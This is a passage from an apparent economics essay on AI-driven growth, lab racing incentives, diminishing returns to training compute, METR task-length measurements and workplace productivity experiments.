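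Hanson's own doubling times also pose a problem for his case. In an economy that doubles every 2.2 weeks, a region that copies everything three months late has about one sixtieth of the leader's output. Trade would let the slower region buy some of what the leader makes, but Hanson's case then depends on the leader continuing to choose trade over force.

### How much a bottleneck can hold back

Economists have since studied when automation would make growth explode. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), describe a loop in which ideas raise output, some of the output becomes machines, and the machines help find more ideas. In the simplest case, growth explodes if

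$$\frac{1}{1-k}\times\frac{b}{h} > 1$$

where $k$ is the weight of machines in producing goods, $b$ is their weight in research, and $h$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find (the $\beta$ of the earlier research equation). With $k$ at one third, $b$ at one half and $h$ at 1, the product is 0.75 and growth settles down. If $k$ rises to 0.6, the product is 1.25 and growth explodes, although people still account for 40 percent of production and half of research.

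That result assumes that plenty of machine work can make up for scarce human work. If it can't, growth depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. In an extreme case, each unit of output takes one hour of each of 100 tasks. If machines do 50 of the tasks at no cost, the same workforce produces twice as much, but making those machines a million times faster doesn't raise output further. Output doubles again only when machines also do 25 of the other 50 tasks, so growth depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks people still do.

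Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks weak links. The Commonplace (2026) reports that in their model, calibrated to US data, automation accounts for much of past productivity growth, but weak links hold growth back until machines can do them too. Consistent with this, US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year on average since 1870, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and semiconductors, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts from Jones's work. In an article translated by 冷眸 (2026) in *AI与我们的经济未来*, Jones says growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, over a period of decades.

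In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get faster growth by letting research in each sector help the others. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in software leads to a further 8 percent improvement in software and 3 percent in chips, while a 10 percent improvement in chips leads to a further 8 percent in chips and 3 percent in software. In either sector alone, gains would shrink from 10 percent to 8 to 6.4. If both sectors start with 10 percent, each next gains 11 percent, then 12.1, so progress accelerates. Higher output also pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough.

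So the disagreement is largely about how quickly AI will automate the remaining tasks. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and find 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. Anthropic's scenarios range from 2.4 to 15.4 percent growth a year, according to *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), and the fastest-growth scenario has 12 percent unemployment. Some of the academic economists in this debate now have a stake in it. Jones became a paid employee of Anthropic in June 2026, after finishing the article, and Anton Korinek, who wrote the feedback paper with Davidson, leads research there, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026).

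Weak links and feedback between sectors both make it harder for a lab to keep the gains. The price of a task rises when it holds back output, and the money goes to whoever can do that task. Chipmakers, power companies and customers can also each bargain for a share if acceleration depends on them.

### What spreading does to the prize gap

In the earlier two-lab example, prizes of 100 and 20 led both labs to race even though each fast lab added a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose AI makes the total prize ten times as large but competition keeps the gap at 80, so first place earns 640 and second earns 560. If both labs are careful, each expects 600, and a lab that speeds up alone expects only 562. If its rival is already fast, a lab expects 518 by being careful and 486 by racing. The larger returns favor caution because a catastrophe would destroy much more than finishing first instead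 of second could add.

This works only if the gains reach the lab that comes second. If they go to customers instead, the prizes might shrink to 10 and 2. The ratio would be the same, so both labs would still race, and each would have less to lose. Wider ownership could restore their caution. If each lab's owners also held investments worth 50 that would survive a lost race but not a catastrophe, a lab with a careful rival could expect 56 from being careful and 53 from speeding up, and both labs would do better by being careful. Hanson's argument therefore weakens the race argument most when the owners of the losing lab share in the wider boom.

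Even then, countries could still be under pressure to keep up with each other. Forethought argues that when economies compete, holding back growth is unstable because the others would outgrow any economy that did so.

### How much risk growth is worth

Everyone might want to take the risk even if no lab had a rival. Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), imagines a society that can use AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. Both the growth and the risk end when the society stops using AI.

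Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1 percent risk of death is then as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gained, so the society starts using AI. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

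How soon they get there depends on the curvature of utility, which is the $a$ in Hanson's savings equation. Doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a half if the curvature is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3.

| Curvature | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
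| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Two people with the same view of the danger could thus disagree by 35 years about when to stop. Someone with a curvature of 2 would accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, because well-being has a ceiling at that curvature. Someone with a curvature of 1 would accept any chance short of certainty. Jones also finds that people would accept much more risk if AI lengthened their lives, since extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

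The speed of growth matters as much as the curvature. If AI raised consumption by only 5 percent a year, a 1 percent annual risk would outweigh the benefit of growth from the start, and the society would never use AI. The society would therefore reject this risk if Moll and Imas are right about the next 10 to 15 years, but accept it under Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth.

Jones's calculation includes no race between labs, and the society in it counts everyone's losses. With a utility curvature of 1, that society still accepts a one in three chance of extinction. A common rule on the speed of development would end the race between labs, but people with those preferences would set a high limit.

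## The case that diminishing returns will slow the spending

People who expect diminishing returns doubt that labs will keep finding it worthwhile to spend more on capability, which every position so far has assumed. Quality rises more slowly as training compute grows, while cost rises in proportion to compute. At some point a profit-seeking lab should therefore stop increasing its spending, even if no rule requires it to and it doesn't fear catastrophe.

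### What a better model costs

A model's quality can be defined as the inverse of its removable error. In line with the later scaling-law estimates, this example assumes that quality rises with the 0.3 power of both model size and training data. A lab that trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data uses a hundred times the compute, but quality only doubles, since $10^{0.3}$ is about 2. If the first model cost $100 million to train, the next doubling costs $10 billion and the one after that $1 trillion.

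In the most generous case that Hao and Merrill allow, revenue grows with roughly the square of quality. If the $100 million model earns $1 billion, a lab in that position would make these profits before serving costs:

| Training cost | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $480 million | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $1 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
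| $10 billion | $4.0 billion | −$6.0 billion |

Profit peaks at a budget of about $480 million. Raising the budget to $1 billion costs another $520 million and brings in only about $390 million.

Toby Ord makes the pessimistic case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In the scaling laws of 2020, loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute, so halving it takes about a million times as much compute. The multiple is this large because the loss includes a part that no amount of compute removes. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. Ord concludes that the laws prove "poor but predictable scaling." Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given quality about threefold each year, but they cut it by the same factor at every step, so the ratio between one step and the next stays the same.

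Some recent gains cost little because they came from expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, which can't last. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ord points out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that labs began with so little of it that they could increase it tenfold at almost no cost. Going from 1 to 10 percent of the compute used in the main training run raises the total by only 9 percent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match what a model gains from using 100 times more compute when it answers. But a lab pays for the extra compute used in answering every time someone uses the model, so it can't spread that cost over more customers.

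The 10,000-fold figure is weakly supported. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read it off a few points on OpenAI's charts, and that labs have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord guessed that adding compute would boost AI progress about half as much as it has since 2020, with appreciable slowing starting in 2027 rather than 2026.

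### A monopolist's training budget

Hao and Merrill work out when a lab should stop. In their model, the number $\gamma$ (gamma) describes how customers' minimum acceptable qualities are spread out. The highest price a lab can charge is proportional to the number of customers whose minimum its model meets, which is

$$f_\gamma(q) = \frac{1 - q^{-\gamma}}{\gamma}$$

where $q$ is quality, on a scale where the first customer appears at 1. When $\gamma$ is 0, the formula becomes the logarithm of $q$. The table shows how the highest price grows, taking the price at a quality of 2 as one unit.

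| $\gamma$ | Quality 2 | Quality 4 | Quality 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| −0.77 | 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

At −1, customers' minimum quality requirements are evenly spread, so each equal step in quality wins the same number of customers. At 0, each doubling of quality wins the same number, and each doubling takes a hundred times the compute. At 1, most customers are satisfied early, and the price cannot exceed two units.

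The lab has no competitors. For any given model, it chooses how much to sell, and selling more lowers the price. Ignoring serving costs, it does best by charging half the highest price any buyer would pay, which makes its revenue proportional to the square of that highest price. It increases model size and data together, because under these assumptions increasing only one of them doesn't improve quality. The only decision left is how large a model to train.

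In the compute-bound case, the lab can get as much data as it wants and pays only for computation. Hao and Merrill get their ceiling of 4.1-fold yearly growth by setting $\gamma$ to 0 in this case, and they conclude from it that training spending is growing too fast to maximize profit. They calculate that the trend would be optimal at a $\gamma$ of about −0.77, where willingness to pay is nearly proportional to quality.

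Training budgets in dollars grow only about 3.6-fold a year, which is under that ceiling, but the ceiling is too high. Hao and Merrill assume that the threefold yearly saving in compute from better methods raises the quality of a model of a given size by 73 percent a year. With an exponent of 0.3, a threefold saving raises quality by only about 18 percent, and a 73 percent improvement would require a 39-fold saving.

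With the smaller figure, and again without serving costs, their profit formula gives a best training budget that grows about 1.8 times a year when $\gamma$ is −1. When $\gamma$ is 0, the budget grows even more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of quality. This strengthens Hao and Merrill's conclusion that spending is growing too fast. Better models alone would justify budgets that grow 3.6 times a year only if willingness to pay rose with about the 1.6th power of quality, which is outside the range they consider. The exception is a market that is just opening up, because with $\gamma$ at −1 the best budget grows as fast as the actual one only while models are less than about 1.8 times as good as the worst model anyone would pay for.

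A budget can grow too fast and still be too small, so growth rates alone can't show that a lab spends too much. But the same formula also implies what share of a model's revenue the lab should spend on training it. With $\gamma$ at −1 and quality well above the minimum, that share is about 30 percent. With $\gamma$ at 0, it is lower and keeps falling as quality improves.

In the data-bound case, the lab has already used all the data it can get. A larger model would add nothing, so cheaper chips only lower the cost of training. With chips improving 37 percent a year, the same training run costs 27 percent less each year, and a profit-maximizing lab's training budget would shrink unless it found more data. Reinforcement learning partly eases the data limit, because a model can practice the same tasks many times and learn from its own attempts.

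### What efficiency gains offset

If labs stopped increasing their training budgets today, cheaper chips and better methods would still give them about 4.1 times as much effective compute each year, which would raise quality by 24 percent. At the current growth in spending, effective compute rises about fifteenfold a year and quality by 50 percent. So if diminishing returns led labs to hold their budgets flat, models would keep improving at roughly half the current pace for as long as the efficiency gains continued.

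Efficiency also makes AI cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and October 2025. For the best-value models, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and, as far as possible, of competition, the paper attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. Epoch AI also puts the overall fall at roughly five- to tenfold a year. If prices fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 two years later, which could bring in many customers who wouldn't have paid the original price.

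But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A lab's rivals benefit from most of the same savings. If they can soon offer last year's quality at a fifth of the price, the lab can't keep charging much for last year's model. Efficiency gains therefore shorten the time a lab has to earn back the cost of its current model, even though they lower the cost of the next one.

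### Whether value grows faster than quality

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which makes each further gain more expensive. But he holds that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature," so he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

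Suppose each tenfold increase in spending raises intelligence by one step. If each step triples the value, returns diminish, because ten times the spending brings only three times the value. If each step multiplies the value by ten, value keeps pace with spending. If value grows super-exponentially with intelligence, the multiplier rises with each step, perhaps from 3 to 6 to 12. Once it passes ten, value grows faster than spending, and a lab that collected a constant share of that value would have no reason to stop before it ran out of money, power or chips.

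Ord concedes in *The Scaling Paradox* that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. If they also grow faster than spending, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. With an exponent of 0.3, revenue would have to rise with about the 6.7th power of quality to keep pace with spending, compared with the square in Hao and Merrill's most generous case.

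Altman doesn't measure how value grows, and Hao and Merrill note that his claim isn't well defined and that he has a clear interest in it. The claim is also about value to society, which a lab may be unable to collect. Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people rarely think about the companies that make transistors. If AI follows that pattern, investors could lose money even if Altman is right about its value.

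OpenAI's finance chief makes a more concrete version of the claim in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). It reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Both roughly tripled each year. If the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue, returns to compute wouldn't be diminishing.

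In the discussion thread, Ord thinks it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, and doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue. Compute and revenue also rise together partly because a company with ten times as many customers needs more chips to serve them, whether or not its models have improved.

### Why a race can outlast poor returns

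Unlike Hao and Merrill's monopolist, a lab with rivals may lose customers if it stops improving its model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between AI models by changing one line of text. The median frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

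The old models worked as well as they had at release, but buyers had better ones to choose from. So a small advantage in quality can move a lot of revenue between labs even when it adds little to total revenue. However, OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, and large companies that have tested one model thoroughly probably switch more slowly. The decline in share also varied a lot by use, and frontier models lost none in translation.

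Imagine two labs that split a market worth $20 billion a year. A better model costs $4 billion to train and would grow the market to only $21 billion, whether one lab trains it or both do. If only one does, that lab gets $16 billion in revenue and its rival gets $5 billion.

| | Neither trains | One trains | Both train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $10 billion each | $12 billion (trains), $5 billion (doesn't) | $6.5 billion each |

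Each lab earns more by training the model, whatever the other does, but together they spend $8 billion to gain $1 billion in revenue. A monopolist would not make that investment. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes the same trap for large technology firms, for which the harm from falling behind is "existential" and the harm from overinvesting is "only financial."

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that compete for a few dominant positions and commit capital early to get ahead. It estimates that they invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount in a conservative baseline, and about three times where demand is less elastic. Many of the firms borrow to invest, and AI hardware has few other uses, so they have to sell it at a heavy loss if revenue disappoints. A race financed this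 way can push spending past the point of diminishing returns and then end in a crash instead of a gradual slowdown.

Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that labs invest too little if their strategies are held fixed. They calculate that the business an improved model takes from rivals is worth only about three quarters of the benefit that buyers get without paying for it. Both results can be consistent with labs losing money, since in the second the money goes to customers.

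A race of this size would delay a slowdown but not prevent it. Tripling a training budget raises quality by only about 18 percent. If budgets keep growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, a lab willing to spend three times the profitable amount reaches its spending limit about ten months later, or about 19 months later if the profitable amount itself grows by a factor of 1.8 a year. To keep increasing budgets beyond that, labs would need stronger competition, better returns or investors willing to cover larger losses.

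### Telling a race from growing demand or a mistake

Spending above what Hao and Merrill's monopolist would choose could mean that labs are racing, that demand is growing for reasons other than quality, or that labs are wrong about future sales. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) treat the spending as a sign of expected profits. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. At most, this spending shows what the firms expect, and they could be mistaken.

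If demand were growing, customers would spend more in total on a model whose quality hasn't changed. To justify the actual growth in training budgets, this demand would have to rise about 60 percent a year with $\gamma$ at −1 and roughly threefold a year with $\gamma$ at 0. Zhang and colleagues' data allow a partial test. Among frontier models still on sale after a year, the median model earned only 8 percent less than after its launch. Its share of sales had fallen sharply, but total sales on the marketplace, OpenRouter, had grown about twelvefold. OpenRouter's sales grew faster than the largest AI developers' revenue, however. If they had grown only as fast, the model's earnings would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

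If labs are racing, each should spend more when a close rival does. Each should also welcome a spending limit that binds everyone, because it could save money without losing customers. A lab that is only meeting demand would lose profit under the same limit. Support for a limit would suggest a race but not prove it, because a lab might also want one for safety.

Losses across the whole industry could come from either a race or a mistake, so the losses alone aren't enough to tell which occurred. The forecasts labs made before spending the money would be more informative. A mistaken lab would have expected to earn its investment back, whereas a racing lab may have foreseen the loss and gone ahead because it expected to lose more by stopping.

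## Evidence on what more compute buys

The argument for diminishing returns is strongest for prediction error. Under the later scaling laws, each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 29 percent of the remaining reducible error. Merali notes in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) that this pattern stayed consistent as training compute grew about ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2025. But customers pay for what a model can do, so evidence about tasks and work is a better guide to whether the spending makes sense.

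### The length of tasks models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. To estimate it, METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has each model attempt every task six times (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It uses the results to estimate how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

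| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. The longest horizon of any model doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. From 2023 on, it doubled every 131 days, with an uncertainty interval of 107 to 161 days.

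Returns to training spending haven't diminished if output is measured by the length of task a model can complete. At 196 days per doubling, that length grows about 3.6-fold a year, as fast as training budgets grow in dollars. At 131 days per doubling, the rate since 2023, it grows 6.9-fold a year, so task length per training dollar has nearly doubled each year.

Some of that growth came from better methods, which labs developed over the same years. If compute and methods both work by raising effective compute, and training compute grows fivefold a year while better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, then compute accounts for 59 percent of the progress and methods for 41 percent. This split is uncertain because, according to Tadepalli, estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by an order of magnitude. If methods cut the compute needed by a factor of ten each year,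 the shares would be reversed.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

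Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This made some of the growth after GPT-4 easier to achieve, but the pace held up afterward. Sonnet 3.7 was already past the easy stretch, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon 5.3 times as long, which is a doubling about every 113 days.

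METR has since had trouble finding hard enough tasks. Its January 2026 set has 31 tasks that should take people at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of them, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability, though it judged the advance roughly on trend.

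*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall require a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, and no such scale exists for capability. This is a good reason to distrust claims about returns to "intelligence." It matters less for a lab's investment decision, since the lab can measure hours of work or dollars instead, but it does mean that a straight line on METR's chart doesn't show whether returns in dollars are diminishing.

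### Why small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

By the formula from Sinha and colleagues, raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the length of task it completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. The gain depends on the proportion of mistakes removed, so the same half-point increase would hardly help a less accurate model. Going from 90 to 90.5 percent lengthens the task from 6.6 steps to 6.9.

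This only partly explains how horizons can grow quickly while error falls slowly. At the current growth rate of effective compute, removable prediction error falls by about a third each year. If mistakes per step fell at the same rate, horizons would grow only 1.5-fold a year, far below the actual rate. Either mistakes on the steps that matter fall much faster than average prediction error, or models have become better at noticing and fixing their mistakes.

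The formula also predicts reliability poorly. If every step carried the same risk of failure, the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time would be about a third of its time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in an earlier version of METR's test, which implies 44 minutes at 80 percent success. The measured figure was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

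One reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model made fewer slips, it would do better on the tasks with mixed results, but that would help little with tasks it doesn't know how to do.

Customers who need reliability also benefit from the trend, but later. METR finds that horizons at 50 and 80 percent success grow at similar rates. With a doubling time of 131 days, the 80 percent figure would take about 11 months to grow from 25 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99 percent success, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

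### Work that a program can't grade

METR built its original tasks to be self-contained and scorable by a program, unlike much paid work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal figures with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measures for the same models on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. By Naam's ratios, the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal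 horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

The gap is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the 80 percent success threshold. If a fifth of the tasks employees hand over are impossible or badly specified, a model would have to complete all the others to reach 80 percent. OpenAI's figures look much better at a 50 percent threshold, since its agents already complete almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The extrapolated horizons are also based on a combined index of benchmark scores, not on METR's own measurements.

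Other tests are consistent with Naam's comparison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met its standard for employees, including the two that lead its capability index. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. However, models are also improving at designing evaluations. A year earlier they were "clearly below the bar", and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are borderline above it.

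### Practice and thinking time

Labs can also use compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks, or to let a finished model work longer on each problem. Both help most when answers can be checked. A model can't learn much from practice if nobody can tell which attempts succeeded. Newsroom America connects this to the large gains in coding and mathematics and the smaller gains in work that requires judgment.

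Labs greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having thought this might produce an eight-hour task horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The horizon's doubling time that year was around 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. Progress therefore sped up by roughly half, without a very large jump. The speed-up is also hard to attribute entirely to reinforcement learning, because labs made other improvements at the same time.

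As Ord argued, the cheap phase of this expansion has to end. If returns then fall, horizons should start to grow more slowly. By late 2026, there was no clear slowdown on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks, and METR's updated chart still showed exponential growth in some capabilities. Ord expected appreciable slowing from 2027, so the prediction hasn't yet been properly tested.

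Compute spent while a model is in use can have very high returns if the model can catch its own mistakes. Suppose the model that gets 99 percent of steps right has a perfect checker that tells it when to try a step again. If its second attempt is also right 99 percent of the time, only one step in 10,000 goes wrong, and the length of task it completes half the time rises from 69 steps to about 6,900. It repeats only 1 percent of the steps, so this takes hardly any extra compute apart from the checking. If the checker missed one mistake in ten, the length would be only about 640 steps, and improving the checker would help far more than allowing a third or fourth attempt.

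Mathematics is close to the ideal case because software can verify a formal proof. In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that had been open for decades. A proof may be worth very little until it is fully correct, so steady improvement can produce a sudden jump in value.

Suppose each attempt at a problem costs $1,000 and a solution is worth $10 million to whoever is paying. If a model has a one in a million chance per attempt, a thousand attempts cost $1 million and have an expected value of only about $10,000. If a better model has a one in a thousand chance, the same budget gives a 63 percent chance of a solution, with an expected value of $6.3 million. A lab that spent heavily to get the better model could still profit. Returns still diminish within a single problem, since another thousand attempts would raise the chance only to 86 percent.

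The mathematics results are good evidence that such jumps happen, but weaker evidence about the return on investment, because a list of solved problems leaves out the cost of the failures and few theorems earn their discoverer $10 million. Software earns revenue more directly, and programs can test much of it automatically. Some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. Their employers presumably expect the work to be worth it, but the figure is extreme and measures spending rather than returns. The failures on complex inference code also show that some programming tasks are hard to check even when the program can be run.

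### Productivity at work

Merali directly tested the link between training compute and economic output. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online, did professional tasks that took 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report, analyzing an experiment, comparing vendor contracts or making slides. Merali randomly assigned each person to work without AI or to use one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert graded it at least 5 out of 7.

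Access to any of the models raised earnings from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute, because people worked faster and earned more bonuses. The gain was $1.58 a minute on analytical and writing tasks. On multi-step tasks that required other tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

Better models saved slightly more time. Tasks took 8 percent less time for each year later that a model was released, and 6.3 percent less for each tenfold increase in training compute. The compute estimate is very imprecise. Its p-value is about 0.31, so a difference at least this large would appear nearly a third of the time if compute had no effect. The implied 95 percent interval runs from roughly a 16 percent reduction in task time to a 6 percent increase.

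Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly gain to compute and 44 percent to better methods. Merali calculated the compute share by multiplying the estimated effect of compute by the growth in training compute, about sixfold a year, and assigned the rest of the gain to methods. Because the estimated effect is imprecise, the data are compatible with compute explaining none or all of the gain. Newer models also tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate may include some of the effect of the methods.

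A 6.3 percent saving can still justify a lot of spending if enough people use the model. Suppose 10 million people each do 1,000 hours of suitable work a year at $50 an hour, or $500 billion in wages. If a lab raises its training budget from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the tenfold increase in compute saves 6.3 percent of that time, the saving is worth $31.5 billion a year. The lab would recover its extra $9 billion within a year if it collected 29 percent of the saving. Raising the budget from $10 billion to $100 billion would save another $29.5 billion a year. Even if the lab collected all of it, recovering the extra $90 billion would take about three years, and by then customers would probably have moved on to a newer model.

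The quality of the analytical work, however, improved with compute only when models did it alone. Merali found that ten times the compute raised the models' average grade by about half a point, and the best models scored above 6, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. Since a grade of 5 earned a bonus, many of them could have made more money by submitting the strong model's answer unchanged. If employers let models do such tasks alone, extra compute could therefore be worth much more than in this experiment.

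Merali's participants used a chat window with little access to tools, so the result for multi-step tasks probably understates what current agents can do. The tasks were also short. Merali extrapolates the yearly gains to a 20 percent increase in US productivity over a decade, but that figure is too high. Merali enters a 175 percent increase in productivity where the formula uses the share of costs that AI saves, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A worker who becomes 175 percent more productive saves 64 percent of the time, which would make the economy-wide gain about 7 percent.

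A newer experiment found a much larger difference between models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match the others' eight-hour results. This was a pilot with a single task, on which a computer could measure success exactly. It compared two products, so it can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

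### One year of progress in different units

The return depends greatly on what one counts. This table converts the estimates to yearly figures, though they cover different models and periods.

| Measure | Change in a year |
|---|---|
| Training budget | 3.6 times as large |
| Removable prediction error | One third lower |
| Length of checkable tasks completed half the time | 3.6 times as long (trend since 2019) or 6.9 times (trend since 2023) |
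| Grade for models working alone, from growth in compute | 0.4 points higher out of 7 |
| Time people take when working with AI | 8 percent lower |
| Grade for people working with AI, from growth in compute | No measurable change |

Only task length has grown as fast as the budget, and only on tasks that suit AI unusually well. Whether a lab profits from longer tasks depends on how much more customers will pay for them, which Hao and Merrill had to assume.

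Nobody has published a good measurement of how much more customers will pay for a model trained with more compute. A lab could measure this by training several versions of a model that differ only in compute, offering each to a randomly chosen group of customers for real projects, and recording what each group was willing to pay. Training the models would be the expensive part, and labs already know how to do it because they train smaller versions of their models to forecast prediction error.

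## Evidence on whether automated AI research can sustain itself

A better model can pay for itself without winning new customers if it speeds up the lab's own research. With a fixed stock of chips, fully automated research keeps accelerating only if $r$, the returns to research effort, stays above 1.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that many fields have needed more and more research to keep advancing at the same rate. Chan and colleagues cite their findings on computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, each of which needed substantially more research labor.

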